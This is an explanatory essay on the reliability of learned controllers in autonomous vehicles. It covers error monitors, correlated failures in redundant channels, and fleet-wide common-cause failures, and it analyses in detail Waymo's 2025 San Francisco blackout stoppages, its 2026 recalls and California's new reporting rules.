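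Even this detector, when tested on new kinds of object, caught fewer than 93 percent of the network's errors in the median case, because the network also got some familiar images wrong. This was the most favourable test for novelty detection, since a network that has no label for an object must get it wrong. The detector missed more errors on altered and adversarial images, and it also rejected many images the network had classified correctly. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of one collection, the network's accuracy fell only from 94 to 80 percent, so a detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

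In the yard, a perfect novelty detector would stop the vehicle for all 100 flatbeds and use five times the budget. A perfect error detector would stop it ten times and use half the budget. It would also respond when the vehicle gets a puddle wrong, which may happen even though the vehicle sees puddles regularly.

Guérin and colleagues also tested real monitors. One, Outside-the-Box, records the range of the network's internal activations on its training images and rejects any image whose activations fall outside that range. On average, it caught 75 percent of the network's errors, and the network was wrong on 68 percent of the images it rejected. The second figure is high only because errors were common in the tests. If the network was wrong on a third of the test images, a monitor with these averages must have rejected about 18 percent of the images the network got right. In the yard, where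 one situation in 10,000 leads to a failure, it would stop the vehicle about 18,000 times per 100,000 situations, and seven or eight of those stops would be useful.

The network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these had widened the range that the monitor treated as normal. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, the monitor caught 77 percent of errors instead of 75, with hardly any loss of precision.

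In a separate 2022 paper, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, the same group proposed judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system. Safety gain is the harm the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful service lost by using the monitor. For the yard vehicle's monitor, these correspond to nine failures prevented, one remaining and 581 unnecessary stops. A single accuracy score would not distinguish the remaining failure from the unnecessary stops.

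These results are for image classifiers, but robots also need object detection, where the network must find objects as well as label them. Dario and colleagues note that very few techniques exist for object detection. They describe one approach that looks for detections that are inconsistent over time, such as an object that changes its label or vanishes between frames. It would catch a trailer that the network detects in some frames but not others, but it would miss one that the network never detects.

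### Why two channels fail together

Another way to catch errors is to add a second controller and compare the two. If each fails in one situation in 10,000 and they fail independently, both fail in one situation in 100 million. In the yard vehicle, both would then fail together about once in 333 years.

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why this is too good to be true, even for programs written by teams that never communicate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the argument. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. This is the input's difficulty. For any given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the operational profile, this gives

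P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result for independent failures. The second is the variance of difficulty over the inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. When one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

For the yard vehicle, θ is one in ten for flatbeds and one in ten million for everything else. Both channels fail together with probability 0.001 · 0.1², or one in 100,000. That is three joint failures a year, 1,000 times as many as if the channels failed independently. Adding the second channel therefore reduces failures tenfold, while independence would give a ten-thousandfold reduction.

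The result could be worse. Suppose that every controller trained on this yard's data fails on flatbeds seen end-on at dusk and handles all the others correctly. If the hard ones make up a tenth of flatbeds, each controller still fails on one flatbed in ten, but the second channel prevents no failures because both controllers fail on the same flatbeds.

The best-known test of independence came a year after Eckhardt and Lee's paper. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately, ran each on a million test cases, and compared the results with those of another version that they presumed correct. The versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Many people cite this as a reason not to use multiple versions, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that when the experimenters combined versions in threes and took the majority answer, the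 triples were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. Some triples were still considerably worse than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular system.

In 1989 Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

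The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two such channels would fail together less often than independent ones. A camera that performs poorly at dusk and a laser scanner that performs poorly in snow might come close to this. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. It was positive in the Knight–Leveson data, and negative in another experiment that they call rather contrived.

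Using different methods also costs money and takes attention. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. The 747 control laws that Sha describes are presumably a simpler function, not a second version of the same program. In lecture slides on Sha's article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo says that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

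The same argument applies to a monitor, which is also a second channel. The calculation of nine useful stops assumed that the monitor flags the ten dangerous flatbeds as often as the other 90. If the ten flatbeds it misses out of 100 are the ten on which the vehicle fails, none of the 590 stops prevents a failure. This could easily happen if the monitor and the controller were trained on the same recordings. A supplier's claim that a monitor detects 90 percent of unusual scenes is therefore compatible with zero to ten silent failures per 100,000 situations.

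### Several learned models at once

Machida (2025) notes in a talk on multi-version learning that training a second network costs much less than writing a second program. The lower cost also makes Eckhardt and Lee's model easier to use. Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody can estimate an input's difficulty in practice, because doing so would take many independently written programs. But a developer can train 20 networks from different random starting points and count how many fail on each flatbed. This measures how much diversity the training process produces, but not the effect of using different recordings.

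The table compares four arrangements for the yard vehicle over a year. It assumes that networks fail independently within the class of flatbeds and that each stop lasts 30 seconds.

| Arrangement | Silent failures | Stops | Minutes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| One network with the novelty monitor | 3 | 1,770 | 885 |
| Two networks, stop if they disagree | 3 | 54 | 27 |
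| Three networks, majority decides | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing two networks prevents as many failures as the novelty monitor, with about a thirtieth of the stops. The networks almost never disagree in ordinary situations, and a flatbed that both handle correctly causes no stop. However, if both networks fail on the same flatbeds, they never disagree about those flatbeds, and all 30 silent failures remain.

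The comparison also works only for questions with one right answer, such as whether an object is in the way. Two good driving policies may pass a parked trailer on different sides. If such harmless disagreements occurred in 1 percent of situations, they would cause 3,000 stops a year.

Machida measured how the choice of pair affected reliability on a standard collection of handwritten digits. He ran two networks on two versions of each image, the original and one with added noise, which allowed six pairings of results. The system gave an answer only if both results in the pair agreed. Its reliability ranged from 99.16 to 99.67 percent, so the worst pairing let through 2.5 times as many errors as the best. But he defines reliability as the probability that the system does not output an error, so a refusal to answer counts as a success. A system that never answered would score 100 percent,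 even though a vehicle has to stop at each refusal.

Some of Machida's pairings used a single network on two versions of an image. Programmers tried the same method decades ago with the programs from the Knight–Leveson experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that when a program failed and ran again on slightly altered input, its chance of failing again varied from 0 to 99 percent, depending on the fault. Only a test on recordings of flatbeds can therefore show whether a second camera a metre to the side would reveal the flatbed.

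Machida also reports driving simulations in which three object-detection networks of different sizes voted. His team damaged networks by randomly changing their weights. The vote could tolerate one damaged network, but not more severe damage. When the system regularly replaced damaged networks with healthy copies, there were no collisions on any tested route. This is good evidence about corrupted memory, which affects one network at a time and can be fixed by restoring the original weights. Restoring them would not fix a gap in the training data, because the healthy copy has the same gap. If the three networks learned from the same images, they probably all share the gap and would all report a clear road.

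## One controller in many machines: failures that strike a fleet together

Three networks in one vehicle may share a gap in their training, but a hundred vehicles that run the same network share all of its gaps because their weights are identical.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several machines or channels at once from a shared cause. The depot's 100 vehicles fail together when a difficult input reaches all of them at the same time, as in a snowfall or a power cut, or when they all depend on something that runs short, such as remote operators. A shared fault alone does not make them fail together, because they may come across end-on flatbeds at different times and so fail independently. Even then, they leave service together if the owner learns of the fault from one vehicle and withdraws the controller from all of them.

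### Equal availability, unequal years

Suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 works 5,000 hours a year and fails once a year on average, for 30 minutes. Each vehicle's availability is 99.99 percent whether the vehicles fail separately or all at once.

| | Vehicles fail independently | Vehicles fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Availability of each vehicle | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Average downtime of the fleet in a year | 500 vehicle-hours | 500 vehicle-hours |
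| What the owner has to deal with | 1,000 failures of one vehicle | One failure of 1,000 vehicles |
| Time with more than three vehicles down | About 1 minute a year | 30 minutes a year |
| Share of years without any failure | Practically none | 37% |

Both fleets would do the same amount of harm if harm grew in proportion to the number of stopped vehicles, but on city streets it probably grows faster. Drivers can go around one stopped car, but 1,000 stopped cars also block the detours, and there are not enough tow trucks to clear them.

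The fleets also provide different evidence. The independent fleet has about 1,000 failures a year, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 3 percent. The fleet whose vehicles fail together has a 37 percent chance of a year with no failures. An analyst who treated that year as 1,000 independent vehicle-years would conclude from the rule of three that a vehicle fails at most once in 333 years, when the true average is once a year.

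The same mistake is possible in the yard vehicle's contract. Three years of operating 100 vehicles can show that long silent failures are rare enough, but only for failures that depend on what each vehicle individually encounters. For causes that affect the whole yard at once, those three years provide no more evidence than three years with one vehicle.

### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, a nuclear engineer, proposed the simplest model of common causes in the 1970s, for redundant safety equipment. It splits each machine's failure rate λ into two parts. Failures that strike the machine alone have the rate (1 − β)λ, and failures that strike every machine at once have the rate βλ. A fleet of n machines then has

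single failures at a rate of n(1 − β)λ

fleet-wide failures at a rate of βλ

For the fleet of 1,000, with one failure per vehicle per year and 30 minutes per failure, this gives:

| β | Single failures a year | Fleet-wide failures | Standard deviation of the fleet's yearly downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Never | 16 vehicle-hours |
| 0.1% | 999 | One in 1,000 years | 22 vehicle-hours |
| 1% | 990 | One in 100 years | 52 vehicle-hours |
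| 10% | 900 | One in 10 years | 159 vehicle-hours |
| 100% | 0 | One a year | 500 vehicle-hours |

The average is 500 vehicle-hours in every row. The spread rises quickly because a fleet-wide failure is 1,000 times as large as a single-vehicle failure, and its size is squared in the variance, as the duration of a long failure is. Common causes already contribute half the variance when β is 1/n, or one in 1,000 here. A larger fleet therefore needs a smaller β to be equally predictable.

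Engineers commonly assume a β of 1 to 10 percent for redundant hardware, and lower it if the designers have separated the channels or bought them from different suppliers. Neither measure makes sense for copies of one model. Their β depends mainly on where the vehicles work. Vehicles in one city share the same weather and power grid, whereas most triggers would reach only a tenth of a fleet spread evenly over ten cities. β is close to one for withdrawals, because an owner who no longer trusts a controller has no reason to trust its copies.

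The model assumes that a common cause disables every machine or none. The binomial failure rate model refines this by letting each shock disable each machine independently with some probability p. This suits a power cut better, because some cars will be parked or on streets where the lights still work. Simultaneous failures also last longer, which neither model covers.

### When helpers run short

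A robotaxi that waits for a remote helper recovers quickly only if a helper is free. Suppose a company has 40 helpers who each clear one request a minute, and its cars normally send 20 requests a minute. Nearly every car gets a helper at once. Then a power cut raises the rate to 60 requests a minute for half an hour. The queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600, so a car that joins it at that point waits

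600 / 40 = 15 minutes

When requests fall back to 20 a minute, the helpers need another half hour to clear the queue, because new requests take up half their time. Over the whole hour, the cars send 2,400 requests. The average wait is 7.5 minutes, and 87 percent of requests wait more than two minutes.

| Requests a minute for half an hour | Requests waiting at the end | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
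| 30 | 0 | Almost none |
| 45 | 150 | 4 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 90 | 1,500 | 38 minutes |
| 120 | 2,400 | 1 hour |

The controller is no worse than usual in any row of the table. The same hesitation that causes a minute of downtime on an ordinary day causes a quarter of an hour when enough cars hesitate together, so even a very large record of ordinary days would give a misleading downtime distribution. Fleet size also matters, because with half as many cars and the same 40 helpers, the power cut would produce 30 requests a minute and no queue.

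The calculation ignores two opposing effects. A waiting car sends no new requests, so in a fleet of fewer than 1,000 cars the queue would stop growing before it reached 600. But a waiting car may block other cars, which then need help too.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

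Most of the details come from two filings with the state's utilities commission, which issues permits for robotaxi passenger services. One is by Waymo (2026), and the other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope with them for several hours |
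| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to bring cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests begin to rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
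| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, up to 64 according to the SFMTA. The filings show that the figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis on a web page by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is the number of stops, about two per car.

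Waymo objects that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some may have been due to erratic drivers, congestion or a car waiting behind another stationary vehicle. The company also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. The fleet still blocked an ambulance, even though the controller handled most dark intersections correctly.

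Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders also backed up. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day, nearly all unrelated to robotaxis. The SFMTA cites a smaller, earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

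The city identified 42 reported incidents involving robotaxis, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city considers these counts far too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also knows of at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car themselves, while Waymo knows of two.

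A shortage of assistants explains much of this timetable. Requests could increase all afternoon without causing trouble until they exceeded what the assistants could answer, and a backlog would have remained after the suspension of service. Nightfall, shortly before 5 pm, may have made the cars send requests more often. The shortage doesn't explain the car at the substation, which was in the way almost three hours before the surge.

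In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests other possible explanations. The cars may have rejected the assistants' advice, or a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than the shortage alone would have. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, the assistants may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. If the power cut had disabled all wireless communication, more assistants would not have helped.

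Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The second change shortens the queue, but more decisions go unchecked. As with a monitor's threshold, reducing safe stops this way may increase silent failures.

California also set time limits in rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When officials close off an emergency area electronically, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. That limit applies only to sending the instruction, so a car that is stuck until somebody helps it could still be there long afterwards.

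### At least 53 vehicle-hours

The judge in the commission's proceeding asked Waymo how long the stops had lasted. Waymo gave the number of stops but not their lengths. The company treats the detailed data in its quarterly reports as confidential, and at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car, according to SFCTA.

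The published figures do give a minimum. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least

1,593 × 2 minutes = 53 vehicle-hours

If all 829 cars had spent the full 11 hours in the area, the stopped time would be 0.6 percent of their time there, nearly 60 times what 99.99 percent availability allows. Most cars were probably there for less time, which would make the share larger. However, the stopped time includes some ordinary waiting in traffic, because the commission counts from the moment a car stops, even for a routine reason.

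The true total could be far higher. If stops averaged 15 minutes, it would be about 400 vehicle-hours. The retrieved cars matter most for the tail of the downtime distribution, since 64 cars standing for an hour each would add up to more downtime than the minimum total for all 1,593 stops.

The missing durations would also show how many cars were stopped at the same time. Suppose half of the stops began between 5 and 6 pm, or about 13 a minute. About 27 cars would have been stopped at any moment if the stops lasted two minutes on average, and about 200 if they lasted 15.

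They would also help identify the cause. If the waits grew longer after 5 pm as requests accumulated, more assistants or fewer requests would have prevented most of the trouble. If cars had waited just as long at 1 pm, the company would have to look for another fault, such as cars rejecting advice.

### One car fails and the whole fleet is recalled

During the blackout, hundreds of cars encountered the same trigger. The 2026 recalls covered thousands of cars after only a few had failed. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The cars usually stay on the road, and the maker changes their software or restricts where they may drive.

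On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that it might be unable to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted driving for its whole driverless fleet at times and places where fast roads were likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May, covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo reported that 100 percent of them have the defect, whereas a badly welded bracket might affect only a few percent of the vehicles in a recall.

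The construction-zone recall followed in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips the next day, began installing new software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles.

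These 13 entries happened on only three days, which suggests that one car after another entered the same closures. They therefore provide little more information about the failure rate than three independent events would. Three events between 11 April and 18 May is about one every 13 days. By the rule of three, the fleet would need 38 days of freeway driving without another such event to show that the new software had reduced the rate at all, and more than a year to show a tenfold reduction. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after the first update, so its confidence in the fix must have come mostly from other evidence, such as simulation or test drives.

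*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) adds that the last three came three days after Waymo, to keep its cars away from freeway closures, had narrowed the conditions in which they could drive. Cars had therefore entered closed lanes again after the April restrictions, the June software and the narrower November limits.

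On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone on 5 November and another that, the next day, had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide the same day as the ban (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its service on other streets continued.

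Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car obeyed the officer, and then something blocked its view of him. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May, which would mean the fleet drove with this fault for about six months before Waymo finished updating it on 6 November.

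| Fault | Vehicles | Restriction on driving | New software on the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Same day | Still in development 16 days later |
| Entering construction zones (June recall) | 3,871 | One day after the seven entries | 41 days after the restriction |
| Entering closed freeway lanes (November recall) | 4,488 | Narrower limits on 6 November, no freeways from 11 November | Still in development on 30 November |
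| Losing sight of an officer directing traffic | 4,488 | None reported | About six months after the crash |

A restriction can take effect within a day, but new software takes weeks or months, and the service stays withdrawn in the meantime. Waymo's driverless freeway service was closed for 37 days from 19 May and for at least 19 days in November, or 56 of the first 334 days of the year. Its availability over that period was therefore at most 83 percent, even without counting the April restrictions. It was lower still if freeway rides resumed only from late July, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The two reopening dates may refer to different things, such as the first trips without passengers and the first with them.

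Withdrawals also far exceed the blackout in total downtime. If each of the 3,871 cars would have spent 1 percent of those 37 days on freeways, the fleet lost about 34,000 vehicle-hours of freeway service, more than 600 times the minimum for the blackout. An owner who compared the two by total downtime would rank the planned withdrawal as much worse. But nobody waited for an ambulance because of the withdrawal, and a trip on ordinary streets could often replace the freeway trip.

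School buses are another case of recurrence. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district listed 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November 2025 that new software was in place. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it is examining came after the update, according to The Straits Times.

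The updates may have reduced these failures even though they recurred. We can't tell, because neither the number of buses and closures the cars met nor the number they handled correctly is public. A fix can work on the recorded cases and fail on similar ones. According to the June report, the cars may have entered the closed freeway lanes because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or because they failed to recognise the construction zone. An update that corrected only one of these problems would have left cars entering closed lanes because of the other.

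### Crash rates and an "imminent hazard"

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. According to company figures reported by Sataua, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or worse. Waymo also says the recent freeway incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV nevertheless called its freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

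Both positions can be correct. A crash rate is an average over everything the cars do, and driving near closed freeway lanes is a tiny part of that. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't raise the crash rate, however close it came to a worker. The DMV judged the cars on one class of input, which is also how the class limits in the yard vehicle's contract work.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence about that class. Even if the 11 entries since October had been independent, they would be compatible with a collision in up to 24 percent of entries. Several happened together, so the true limit is higher. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT whom Sataua interviewed, adds that many of the miles behind the overall figures come from earlier versions of the cars and software.

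The DMV's restrictions last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, but the DMV's public statements don't say how many closures the cars must pass correctly. To show that its cars enter no more than one in 1,000 closures, for example, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an entry. A ban also moves trips to other streets or to human drivers, and if Waymo's comparison with human drivers held on freeways, some of those trips would become more dangerous. Nobody has published enough freeway data to weigh that risk against the risk to road workers.

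### What California now records

Until recently, the California Public Utilities Commission did not require detailed reports of robotaxis that stopped without crashing. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) introduced the "stoppage event", in which a car stops, cannot proceed without help from a remote assistant or someone at the scene, and stays there for a specified time. Waymo's 1,593 stops are stoppage events.

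For each stop of two minutes or more during passenger service, the company has to report:

- when the car stopped, and when it moved again
- where it stood, and whether it blocked a traffic lane, public transport, a crosswalk, an intersection or the path of first responders
- whether it had a passenger, and whether the passenger reached the destination
- how the stop ended and, if staff had to go to the car, when they set out and arrived

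The company must also report monthly figures for all stops of 30 seconds or more, including the mean and median duration and the share that ended with someone removing the car.

Unlike the electricity industry's indices, the monthly figures would distinguish the three yard vehicles. If every failure needed outside help, the figures would show 30 stops a year averaging one minute each for the steady vehicle, one stop a year of 29.5 minutes for the half-hour vehicle, and no stops in nearly every year for the fifty-hour vehicle. But monthly averages cannot distinguish 1,593 stops in one evening from 1,593 spread over a month. Telling them apart requires the start and end times of individual stops, which Waymo treats as confidential. The SFMTA has asked the commission to reject confidentiality claims for stops on public roads, so that cities can plan for emergencies. It also wants companies to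 test their emergency plans with local agencies and update the plans as their fleets grow.

The California DMV changed what companies report to it in 2026. Companies testing cars with a human driver on board used to report every disengagement. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that these reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report a disengagement only when the test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation has stopped the system from driving reliably. For driverless cars, they report immobilizations, in which a person drives the car away or, if it has no manual controls, a remote driver assists it.

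The new count should contain fewer harmless events, but it depends on what each company judges to be a malfunction. If a test driver brakes because the car has mistaken a flatbed for open road, every component may have worked as built, so one company might report a system failure and another might not.

The freeway incidents of 2026 show a larger gap in these counts. A driverless car that passes between cones at speed would appear in none of them unless it got stuck afterwards, because it has not stopped, is not immobilized, and has no test driver to take over. The DMV also collects reports of hard braking and collisions, and police can now issue a notice when a driverless car commits a moving violation, but a car that drives smoothly through a closed lane may trigger none of these. The recall reports describe entries into closed lanes in the most detail, but a company files one only after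 deciding that its cars have a defect.
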